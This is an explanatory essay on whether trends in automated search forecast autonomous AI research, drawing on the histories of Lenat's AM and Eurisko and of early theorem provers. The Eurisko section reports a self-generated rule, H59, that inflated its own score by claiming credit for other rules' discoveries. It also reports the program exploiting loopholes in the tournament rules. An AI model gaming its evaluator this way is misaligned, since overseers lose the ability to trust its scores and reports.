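# Whether capability trends in automated search predict progress in autonomous AI research

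## What the inference from better search to autonomous research claims

Autonomous AI research is research on artificial intelligence (AI) in which an AI system chooses the questions, runs the experiments and judges the results without people directing each step. Several leading AI companies want to build systems that can do it. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites this goal as a sign of how seriously developers take the prospect.

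Autonomous research is hard to measure directly, so forecasters often start with what is easier to assess, which is how well computer systems search for solutions and reason through problems with checkable answers. Those scores have risen quickly. Forecasting autonomous research from that rise requires an inference with more parts than a brief statement of it suggests.

### The parts of a search system

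Automated search generates candidate solutions, scores them and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The proposer generates new candidates, and the evaluator scores them. The search loop, which many papers call a harness, is the set of rules that select, store and combine past candidates.

A home baker trying to improve a loaf runs a search of this kind. The baker changes the flour or the proving time, bakes, and asks the family to mark the bread out of ten. The baker's hunches are the proposer, the family is the evaluator, and the search loop is returning to the best recipe so far and changing one thing. An experienced baker has better hunches, which improves the proposer but not the evaluator or the search loop. The evaluator can also fail independently of the other parts. If the family marks each loaf after a single bite, sugar will raise the score, and after thirty rounds the bread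 will be almost as sweet as cake. That loaf is a scorer exploit, a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator and does not do the task. A baker who wrote every recipe from scratch, without looking at the earlier ones, would be doing independent sampling, which is a useful baseline for finding out what the search loop contributes.

In current systems the proposer is usually a language model. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, describe a cycle in which the model writes a candidate program, an evaluator scores it, and the best programs go back to the model for more editing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, while Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, relied on rules that started out hand-written. Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of the field, had already described problem solving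 in their Turing Award lecture as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes a test. They thought a system showed intelligence to the extent that it arranged its candidates so that real solutions had a "high likelihood of appearing early", which is what a good proposer does.

### The steps of AI research

Suppose a team suspects that a language model learns faster if its training texts run from easy to hard. The team first has to choose this question over others it could study. It then designs an experiment, deciding how large a model to train, which texts to use, what to compare against, and how big a difference would count. Next, the team writes the code and runs the experiment, which for a large model means spreading the work over many machines and watching for crashes. The team then has to judge the result, since a gain of two percent might be real, or luck, or caused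 by a bug that let test questions leak into the training texts. Finally, it decides whether to repeat the experiment at ten times the size, drop the idea, or investigate something unexpected that turned up in one of the runs.

Other accounts divide the process a little differently. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use four stages and count coding as part of experiment design. Toner and colleagues divide the work by job title. Research engineers mostly write code, keep experiments running and fix bugs, while research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time.

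The most important feature of a research step for automated search is how its result can be evaluated. Code passes or fails its tests within seconds. A training run also produces a number, but only after hours or weeks. Whether the question was worth asking may become clear a year later, from whether other people have built on the answer, and no automated test can measure that. Search as described above therefore fits the middle of the research process much better than its beginning or end.

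### The premises

Written out, the inference has four premises:

1. Scores on search and reasoning tasks are rising on a measurable trend.
2. The trend will continue.
3. The measured tasks resemble the steps of research.
4. The steps that nobody measures will not hold the rest back.

If all four hold, AI systems will begin doing AI research on their own at about the time the trend reaches tasks the size of a research project.

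Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the inference in a note to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper on whether automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. They tentatively extrapolate the recent trend in time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) to tasks of several months by mid-2028, which they say is well within the range of many AI research projects. Most of the note is about the trend, and the third premise appears only in the brief comparison with research projects. Extending the forecast from some projects to the whole field also requires the fourth premise.

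Scores can rise without a matching improvement in ability, so even the first premise, which looks the safest, could be false. Test questions leak into training data, and ways to exploit the scorer accumulate. Developers also tune their systems to whichever test the industry is watching, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If enough of the rise came from these sources, the trend would describe test performance rather than ability, and the premise would be false in the sense that matters.

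The second premise would fail if a driver of the trend ran out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that extrapolation assumes continuity. (Their RAND report is itself partly an experiment, in which language models did most of the drafting.) Extrapolation therefore cannot be used to predict a plateau or a breakthrough, so the error could run in either direction. Chan, Winter and colleagues list several frictions that could slow progress, including limits on computing power and data, and the tendency of any field to need more labour for the same progress once people have found the easy ideas. But AI systems might supply the extra labour themselves, in which case the curve might steepen.

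The third premise fails if tasks get into the tests because they are easy to score, and there is good reason to worry that they do. Toner and colleagues call tasks "messy" if they have vague specifications, a great deal of background, other people to deal with, or success conditions that are hard to measure. They find these tasks badly under-represented in evaluations because clean ones are cheaper to build and repeat. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and ranking research ideas. Using longer tasks doesn't settle the matter, because a task that takes a skilled person a month and is scored by a test suite may have little in common with a month spent working out why a result won't replicate.

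Chan, Winter and colleagues, however, argue that AI research may be automated earlier than most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is done by companies with unmatched data on how they work. The disagreement is over how much AI progress depends on the parts of research with clear measures of success, and whether skill in those parts carries over to the rest.

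The arithmetic behind the fourth premise is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If a share *a* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole goes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*) times faster. If coding takes 60 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even instant coding would make the project only 2.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires automating at least nine tenths of the work. Toner and colleagues also describe a second possibility, the "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers a new kind of contribution that only people can make. Research could then go very fast and still need people throughout. So a single step that resists automation may make a forecast of speed only modestly too high, yet make a forecast of autonomy wrong.

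Errors also compound across steps. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that if each of *r* steps succeeds with probability *q*, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds with probability *q*^*r*. A system that gets each of the six research steps right 90 percent of the time completes the whole sequence correctly only 53 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time does so 89 percent of the time. The formula also weakens the pessimists' case, because a system's success rate on whole projects can stay very low for years while its success rate on single steps improves smoothly, and then rise quickly. However, the formula ignores the fact that researchers go back and repair mistakes.

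### More tries and better proposers

A rising score can come from two quite different places, and a small calculation separates them. Call the hit rate *p*: the share of generated candidates that turn out to be useful. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

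If a proposer produces one useful candidate in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), a thousand tries have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A second thousand raises that to 86 percent and a third to 95, so each batch adds less than the one before. With a harder problem or a weaker proposer, *p* might be 0.000001. A thousand tries then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and reaching 63 percent takes a million. Zhao and Ren show that when *p* is small, the number of tries needed is roughly log(1/*δ*)/*p*, where log is the natural logarithm and *δ* is the acceptable risk that every try fails. For the same *δ*, a hit rate a thousand times lower therefore requires about a thousand times as many tries.

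Under this formula, a system's score can therefore rise because *N* increases, which takes computing power but does not improve the proposer, or because *p* increases, which means the proposer is better. A results table may not show which has happened. A system with *p* = 0.001 and a thousand tries scores 63 percent, the same as a system that succeeds on 63 percent of its first attempts.

In research, it matters a lot whether search improves through more tries or through a better proposer, because every try has to be checked. If a check takes one second, one machine can do a million checks in about twelve days. If a check is a training run that occupies a machine for a day, a million checks take about 2,700 machine-years. More tries therefore help most on steps with an evaluator that is fast and uses little compute, such as writing code that must pass a test. Choosing a research question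 has no such evaluator, so progress there has to come almost entirely from a better proposer. A forecaster who doesn't know which of the two produced a trend can't tell how far it will carry over to research.

The formula also overstates how well brute force works. It assumes that tries are independent, but a model that misinterprets a problem tends to do so the same way every time. If *p* is zero, more tries don't help, and an average hit rate can hide the tasks where *p* is zero. In an example from Zhao and Ren, half the tasks have a hit rate of zero and half have a hit rate of one. Two tries per task solve half the tasks, but the formula predicts three quarters when applied to the average hit rate of 0.5.

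The formula also assumes a perfect evaluator. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance of getting a correct answer is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are correct. More tries raise only the first factor. At a hit rate of *p* = 0.001, a batch of 100,000 candidates contains about 100 good ones. If the evaluator passes every good candidate and mistakenly passes one bad candidate in a hundred, it also accepts 999 bad ones. A random pick from the accepted candidates is then good 9 percent of the time, and generating ten million candidates would not improve that. Raising the hit rate to 0.01 with the same evaluator increases the figure to 50 percent. A stricter evaluator would also increase it, but nobody has an evaluator for research results that works like a test suite.

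### The evidence that bears on the premises

Histories of earlier automated methods are evidence about whether trends continue, since several of those methods also improved and then stopped. The record of search guided by language models, and controlled experiments that give each method the same budget, can show how much of a gain came from the proposer and how much from extra tries or the search loop. Trend extrapolation deals with the capability curve itself. Trials of agents on research projects test more directly than any benchmark of short problems whether the measured tasks resemble research. Measurements from inside AI companies cover steps that public tests leave out. Expert surveys collect judgements on all four premises, usually without separating them.

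New data may not resolve the disagreement between people who expect rapid automation and people who expect a plateau. At the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, each group could explain away evidence against its view. When AI automated one task after another, the first group saw this as the start of an acceleration, while the second saw it as a sign that the easy tasks were running out.

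## Case history: Lenat's discovery programs AM and Eurisko

People suspected that early successes only used up the easy tasks long before language models existed. In 1975 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that began with elementary set theory and reached prime numbers within about an hour of computing time, but produced little of value after that. Lenat spent the following years on a successor, Eurisko, designed to get past the point where AM had stopped. Eurisko's fleet designs won a national war-game tournament twice, and Lenat wrote frankly about what had gone wrong during the work.

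### How AM worked

AM invents mathematical concepts and guesses how they are related, but it cannot prove anything. According to Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), the program starts with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, union and equality, but no numbers. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots, most of them empty at first, for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations. One slot holds the concept's "worth", a rating from 0 to 1,000.

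The definition is a short program in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research at the time, that returns true or false for any object. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the successor program, gives the example of "set of sets", whose definition checks that an object is a set and that every member is also a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" in that code, it gets a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept.

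The program keeps an agenda of tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", and calculates each task's priority from the reasons attached to it. It takes the task with the highest priority, runs the heuristics that apply, and returns to the agenda. The heuristics are about 250 rules of thumb that Lenat wrote, which can fill in a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda. If a concept turns out to have very few examples, one heuristic adds the task of generalising it. If some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of another, a different heuristic creates a new concept for the overlap.

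The heuristics that create concepts are AM's proposer, and the agenda is its search loop. Other heuristics act as the evaluator by raising or lowering a concept's worth. For example, a concept gains worth if the program arrives at it by several routes or if it has an unexpected connection to another concept. AM has no proof checker or outside test to confirm these ratings, so the evaluator is only as good as Lenat's sense of what makes mathematics interesting.

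### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat lists 256 tasks from what he thought was perhaps AM's best run. Task 41 was to find examples of equality. The program found hardly any, so task 42 was to generalise equality. One of the looser definitions was true of any two structures with the same number of elements.

In task 44, AM applied Canonize, one of its 115 starting concepts. Canonize takes two kinds of sameness, one strict and one loose, and looks for a standard form shared by things that match loosely. Here the standard form was a bag (a collection that allows repeats) with one identical token for each element, so a structure with three elements became (T T T). These bags represent numbers the way tally marks do.

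Restricting the old operations to these new objects gave arithmetic. Putting two bags together became addition, and task 57 produced multiplication. Task 90 inverted multiplication, so that 12 gave the bags (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). Task 144 merged the contents of such bags to give a number's divisors. Following a general heuristic that directs the program to inputs for which a function gives extreme outputs, task 149 defined the sets of numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. No number had none, only 1 had one, and many had two, including 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

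At that point the primes were just one of several new sets. Every number that AM had found with three divisors, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, was a perfect square whose square root had exactly two divisors. Because this pattern was unexpected, AM raised the worth of both the primes and the numbers with three divisors. By task 181 it had produced the conjecture that each number is the product of a single bag of primes, which is the unique factorisation theorem.

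Lenat describes the runs behind his results as totally unguided, but his log shows that the user intervened at tasks 137, 142 and 146 to replace AM's inefficient first methods for computing square roots, factorisations and divisors with better ones. This help didn't direct AM to particular concepts. However, all three operations were steps towards the primes and their connection with squares, and AM might not have got so far without the faster methods.

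### Where AM ran out

By the end of a run, AM had added about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them defensible, including some two dozen significant ones, and the other 60 or 70 worthless. The hit rate was therefore about 12 percent counting only the significant concepts, or 65 percent counting all the defensible ones.

AM's results got worse as the run went on. It defined exponentiation at task 128, but found nothing notable in the examples it worked through at tasks 139 and 140, and did not develop the idea further. At task 228, it composed composition with itself, producing enormous operations with almost no use, and 21 consecutive tasks then examined the failures from this work. AM also ran short of memory, but its performance had begun to fall before then.

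In the thesis, Lenat blamed a shortage of heuristics. He had attached specific heuristics to the concepts he supplied, but AM could hardly develop new heuristics itself. The concepts it created therefore had few specific heuristics, and the program fell back on those meant for objects in general.

Lenat wrote that the "right" ten rules for working on rules might make up for AM's lack of them, and he guessed that AM needed only a few more concepts and heuristics to get from number systems to abstract algebra. Extrapolating from AM's first 181 tasks would have given a similar forecast. By 1983, Lenat reported that learning new heuristics had turned out to be much harder than he first realised.

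In his thesis, Lenat also tested which parts of AM mattered. When he set every concept's initial worth to 200, each major discovery took about three times as long. Discoveries also slowed by about a factor of three when AM chose at random from the top 20 tasks instead of taking the top one. But when he removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers and produced nothing exciting in their place.

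A sloppy search loop therefore hurt AM much less than a gap in its starting material. But AM slowed by at least a factor of a hundred when Lenat kept every task on the agenda, chose among them at random and set all the initial worths to 200. He did only a handful of runs and considered AM too ad hoc for the numbers to mean much, so only the large differences are worth relying on.

### Eurisko and the hit rate

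If AM lacked heuristics, the obvious remedy was to search for them as AM had searched for concepts. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to AM's cycle of gathering examples, noticing patterns, testing hypotheses and defining terms. The program must occasionally turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represents its knowledge.

Eurisko stores each heuristic as a unit, the same kind of record that holds a concept, so any heuristic that can modify concepts can also modify heuristics. In principle this removes AM's limit, because better heuristics can help find still better ones. But the early results were repeatedly terrible.

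Lenat eventually concluded that the same mutations often worked on mathematical concepts but almost never on heuristics because of how each was written in Lisp. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many common mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in it. A small change to one of these definitions often gives another meaningful definition, as with the lists of lists. The early heuristics consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one for the conditions and one for the actions, and many of these blocks ran to more than a page. A small change to a block like that almost always gave a useless rule, and often a harmful one.

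A random search is much less likely to find a particular expression if the expression is long. In a language of ten words, a random three-word string has one chance in a thousand of matching a particular three-word expression. For a six-word expression, the chance is one in a million. Mutating code that already works is less blind, but it also becomes less likely to succeed as the code gets longer.

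This diagnosis also applies to AM's decline. As AM built concepts on top of one another, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the mutations stopped working well. In his thesis, Lenat attributed the decline to missing heuristics instead. Both explanations could be true, since better heuristics would have guided the mutations and shorter definitions would have reduced the need for guidance. None of Lenat's experiments on AM distinguished between the two explanations.

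Lenat and his colleagues fixed the problem by changing how heuristics were represented. They looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave each kind its own slot. For example, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so final printing became a slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the mutations began to produce valid heuristics again. People did much of this work over about six years. Eurisko later defined some slots as well, on average one for every seven heuristics it found.

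One example shows how Eurisko's search for heuristics went once it worked. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another rule recommended generalising any operator with such a record, and it applied to H12 because a heuristic is a kind of operator. Eurisko made a copy of H12 that used OR in place of AND in one of its conditions. The copy registered as potentially relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. A rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions became permanent, which was a small improvement to the program's own search.

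Eurisko's attempts at ordinary programming also support Lenat's diagnosis. When it altered large Lisp functions, the changes almost always produced errors. It succeeded only with functions in unit form, where each slot held a small piece of code of a known type. This is the closest the project came to a controlled comparison, because the same program modified functions in two representations, but Lenat gives no success rates for either.

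Lenat reported that in about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, 200 of which proved interesting. They included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful slots, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that this might be because elementary mathematics has few easy discoveries left, or because the program's mathematical knowledge was in too rigid a form.

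Circuit design went better, with about one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. Lenat remarked that if the rate were one in a billion, the task would not suit automation in the 1980s.

### When the program could change its own rules

Lenat stored Eurisko's main control loop in units too, so that the program could modify it. This was the most direct form of self-improvement in the project, but the program's changes to its control code always resulted in bugs. Lenat attributed this partly to Eurisko's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

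The scoring of heuristics had a subtler problem. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see why the rule scored so well. After watching it closely, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, so it was credited for other rules' work.

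H59 exploited the scorer in a way also seen in current systems. It was hard to stop because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code and could have altered any safeguard as well. The team solved this by putting a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

Another new heuristic directed Eurisko to delete every machine-written heuristic. This heuristic was itself machine-written, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. Both episodes show a difficulty with self-modifying search that a better proposer doesn't solve. If the proposer can affect the evaluator, candidates can raise their scores without doing anything useful.

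### The Traveller tournament

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war-game version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fights other players' fleets. Tactics are trivial in most battles, so the fleet's design decides the result. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there are around 10^50 possible ships and even more possible fleets.

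Lenat and his team entered 146 units by hand to represent the weapons, types of damage and other parts of the game. Eurisko could use these units to simulate a battle between two fleets in 2 to 30 minutes, and the clear result let it evaluate designs. It started from a respectable design of 20 large ships. The game's designers had concluded from computer modelling that a fleet of about 20 huge ships was best, and most players agreed.

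At first, Eurisko changed the fleet at random and tested each version in simulated battles. It then compared winners with losers and turned the differences into rules that guided later changes. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships or heavier armour. One general rule it found was to choose values near an extreme but not at it.

Some of Eurisko's best ideas came from accidents. In one battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, agile lifeboat that the larger ships' weapons repeatedly failed to hit. Eurisko made a rule of including one such ship, then searched for a design that could destroy it in case an opponent used one too.

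After about 1,300 hours of machine time, Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. At the 1981 national tournament, most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges, the opponent had nothing left. The fleet won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a redesigned fleet.

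The second win makes luck a less likely explanation, and some of the general rules from 1981 still worked under the new conditions. But Lenat says plainly that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the game and little that was useful for real naval design. In the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This is good play in a tournament, where the rules define the task, but it would be a scorer exploit if the aim were to design ships that could survive a real battle.

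Lenat's own contribution makes the result harder to interpret. About every 12 hours of machine time, he reviewed the program's work, removed rules he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to about a hundred reviews. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win and Eurisko with 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone.

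This split is an impression, not a measurement. Lenat reports no run in which Eurisko worked without his reviews, and none in which he used the simulator without Eurisko's heuristics. He thought random sampling was unlikely to succeed in such a large space, which is plausible, but he reports no test of that for the fleet either. The second-placed player in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet. If that player designed it without a program like Eurisko, a person could come close to Eurisko's design unaided.

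For forecasting autonomous research, Lenat's 60 percent share of the credit matters more than the win. Eurisko generated the unusual designs and could test them in simulated battles. Lenat decided which of its general conclusions made sense and kept it from spending long periods on bad ones. His work was much closer to the part of research that nobody has a fast way to evaluate.

### What other researchers made of it

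Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, criticised how Lenat had presented his results. They argued that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, and that the written account of the program didn't match the details of what it did. Other researchers therefore had no firm basis to build on, and couldn't tell how much of a discovery came from general heuristics and how much Lenat had built in from the start.

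Parts of Lenat's thesis support critics' doubts about how much AM discovered on its own. Lenat presents AM as a simple agenda with a collection of general rules, but he also mentions that the heuristics are often interwoven in large pieces of program, which made it hard to trace what each one contributed. AM's discovery of numbers also depended on Canonize, a specialised operation that was among its starting concepts. Lenat warned against adding any rule that would lead only to one desired discovery, and he accepted that AM's starting concepts and heuristics in some sense "encode" what it finds.

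Lenat and Brown responded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They explained AM's success through the relationship between a concept's form and its content, and argued that representation is crucial to forming theories. This makes AM easier to understand but less impressive, because much of its power came from the fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics. It also supports part of Ritchie and Hanna's case. If AM's success depended so heavily on its representation, readers of the original thesis had reason to be unsure what the heuristics had achieved.

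Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT, built a new version of Eurisko, called Cyrano, in the mid-1980s. He concluded that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if its own operations can use the concepts it produces as inputs. A line of discovery ends when it produces something those operations can't use. AM met this condition for a while. It could apply its inversion operation to multiplication and use the result in the operation that finds divisors, and the divisors led to primes.

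Haase's condition and Lenat's diagnosis concern different failures. A program could accept all its own products as inputs and still have a hit rate too low to find anything, as AM's self-compositions suggest. It could also have a high hit rate for one round and then be unable to build on the results. Continued progress requires both a sufficient hit rate and the ability to build on results, and a record of early discoveries doesn't show that either will last.

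Lenat built both programs, chose which runs to describe, and judged most of the results himself. His account is still good evidence that automated search can progress quickly through several levels of a subject and then stall while it has plenty of tasks left on its agenda. But we can't tell from it how often search methods stall, or which of the possible causes was responsible. It is therefore weak support for general claims about self-improving AI, although Eurisko became an example in the dispute on that subject between the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

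For decades, other researchers also had no public copy of the code to check. Source files for both programs have since turned up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory, and enthusiasts have got a version of Eurisko running again. Researchers can now compare the heuristics in the code with Lenat's descriptions of them, which is needed to assess Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. Repeating the tournament result would be harder, because it would require the Traveller units and some substitute for Lenat's decisions, on a hundred or so occasions, about which rules to keep.

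## Case histories: theorem provers and genetic programming

Lenat judged most of AM's concepts himself, so it is hard to know how good they were. Two other early forms of automated search, theorem proving and genetic programming, had much more reliable evaluators. A simple program can check a theorem prover's proofs line by line. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection, did much of its best work in engineering, where a simulator can measure how well a design performs. In each field, a leading researcher extrapolated from early gains and published a forecast.

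A forecast of autonomous research based on trends in automated search can go wrong because the search method stops improving, because it improves only on its own kind of problem, or because researchers and funders move to something else. A stall is evidence against the assumption that trends continue, and narrow improvement is evidence against the assumption that the measured tasks resemble research. A loss of interest is weak evidence about either assumption.

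### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proves theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Its test problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

The program works backwards from the theorem it has to prove. It looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. If it finds none, it looks for a simpler statement from which the target would follow, and tries to prove that.

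One theorem in the chapter is (*p* ⊃ ¬*p*) ⊃ ¬*p*, where ⊃ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". It means that a statement that implies its own negation is false. One of the axioms is (*p* ∨ *p*) ⊃ *p*, where ∨ means "or". Replacing *p* with ¬*p* gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) ⊃ ¬*p*. *Principia* defines *p* ⊃ *q* as ¬*p* ∨ *q*, so ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* can be rewritten as *p* ⊃ ¬*p*, which gives the theorem.

The Logic Theorist is best known for proving 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, trace the figure to experiments run on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and published by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1957. For each theorem, the program could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove. The score therefore measures how often it could prove the next theorem given all the earlier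 ones, not how many it could have proved from the axioms alone.

The result also fell short of an earlier forecast. Before the program ran on any machine, Simon's family and students acted out its parts by hand, and these simulations suggested that it would prove all of the chapter's theorems. An earlier paper by Shrager, also called *Executable Archaeology* (2026), puts the number of theorems at 60-odd. At least one of the theorems that the program missed was impossible to prove with its methods, so more computing time would not have helped with that one.

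Moews and Shrager got two published versions of the program running again. After some repairs, the 1956 version proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The 1963 version proved 33, plus two by doubtful steps. The 1963 program was a teaching example with bugs of its own, and nobody had designed it to beat the earlier score, so its lower score doesn't mean that seven years passed without progress.

### The ten-year prediction

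*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of a lecture Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

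The blog Conversable Economist quotes much of the lecture in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), including the grounds for its predictions: recent programs, such as the Logic Theorist, and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The lecture also warned that there were still very few examples of successful programs. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the lecture.

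Simon and Newell extrapolated from one kind of problem to another as well as forward in time. They called a problem ill-structured if its variables were words or symbols instead of numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practical algorithm could solve it. They claimed that computers had begun to solve such problems. Proving a theorem in logic involves symbols, and they had no efficient algorithm for it, but the goal is exact because a sequence of steps either is a proof or isn't. Success at theorem proving was therefore no evidence about problems with vague goals, such as judging the quality of an educational system, one of the lecture's examples.

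The ten years ended in 1967 with no such theorem. Computer chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

### Resolution

Theorem-proving methods did improve during those ten years. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam introduced the resolution rule for propositional logic in 1960. In 1965 John Alan Robinson added unification, a procedure that finds the substitutions needed to make two expressions match. This extended resolution to first-order logic, which can also express "every" and "some".

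The Logic Theorist needed something like unification. When Moews first ran the 1956 program, it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable, and looped forever.

Resolution proves a statement by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction. Suppose the aim is to prove that 12 is not odd. The prover starts with three known facts and the denial of the goal, each written as a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or":

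1. *x* is not a multiple of 4, or *x* is even.
2. *y* is not even, or *y* is not odd.
3. 12 is a multiple of 4.
4. 12 is odd. (This is the denial of the goal.)

If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution cancels the statement against its negation and joins whatever is left of the two clauses. Substituting 12 for *y* in clause 2 and cancelling against clause 4 leaves "12 is not even". Substituting 12 for *x* in clause 1 and cancelling against this new clause leaves "12 is not a multiple of 4". Cancelling that against clause 3 leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so clause 4 must be false and 12 is not odd.

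Unlike the Logic Theorist, a systematic search by resolution is guaranteed to eventually find a proof by contradiction for any statement that follows from the axioms. But the guarantee sets no limit on the time or memory the search will need.

### Why longer proofs are so much harder

If each step of a proof offers *b* choices, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences of *d* steps. With ten choices at each step, a computer that can try ten billion sequences can cover every proof of up to ten steps. A computer ten times faster covers only one step more. A better proposer can multiply the length of proof within reach. If it cuts the choices from ten to three, the original computer can cover 20 steps.

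With resolution, the search can grow even faster than this, because every new clause can combine with all the existing ones. Suppose a prover starts with 100 clauses, tries every pair, and gets a new clause from one pair in ten. After one round it has about 600 clauses, after two about 18,000, and after three about 16 million. Few of these will be relevant to the goal. Most of the work on theorem provers has been on how to choose which clauses to combine and which to throw away.

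This arithmetic makes early success a poor guide to later progress. A new prover's score rises fast while it is solving the problems with short proofs. If the next problems need proofs twice as long, the same rate of hardware improvement may barely raise the score.

### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

The strongest candidate for Simon and Newell's theorem came in October 1996. In 1933 Edward Huntington had published three equations from which all of Boolean algebra follows. (Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".) Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third one:

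*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

Here + can be read as "or" and *n* as "not". Neither man could prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students also studied the problem. McCune (1996) announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that EQP, a theorem prover developed at Argonne National Laboratory, had found a proof. The successful search took about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

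EQP finished a proof that people had begun. Around 1979 Larry Wos suggested that Steve Winker look for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Winker proved by hand, with insights from earlier computer searches, that it was enough to find two elements *C* and *D* for which *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). EQP showed that such elements always exist by assuming that they didn't and deriving a contradiction.

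EQP also needed a way to limit its search. The order and grouping of terms in a sum don't matter, so two sums can match in a huge number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching *x* + *x* + *x* with *y* + *z* + *u* + *v*, which has 1,044,569 solutions. One of EQP's heuristics keeps only 139 of them, but using it removes the theoretical guarantee that EQP will find every proof.

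McCune used EQP's output to guide an older Argonne prover, Otter, in producing a more detailed proof, and then had a very simple program check every step. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every proof of the result known by 2000 was still based on EQP's.

The computer proof of Robbins's conjecture came 39 years after the lecture in which Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem within ten years. It is doubtful that this proof fulfilled the prediction, because Robbins had stated the theorem some sixty years earlier.

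### Why EQP did not become a mathematician

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* (2024) that automated reasoning had had "almost no impact at all on mathematics". Other researchers had used similar provers on loops and quasigroups, which are algebraic structures with few axioms, but most mathematicians regarded the results as little more than curiosities.

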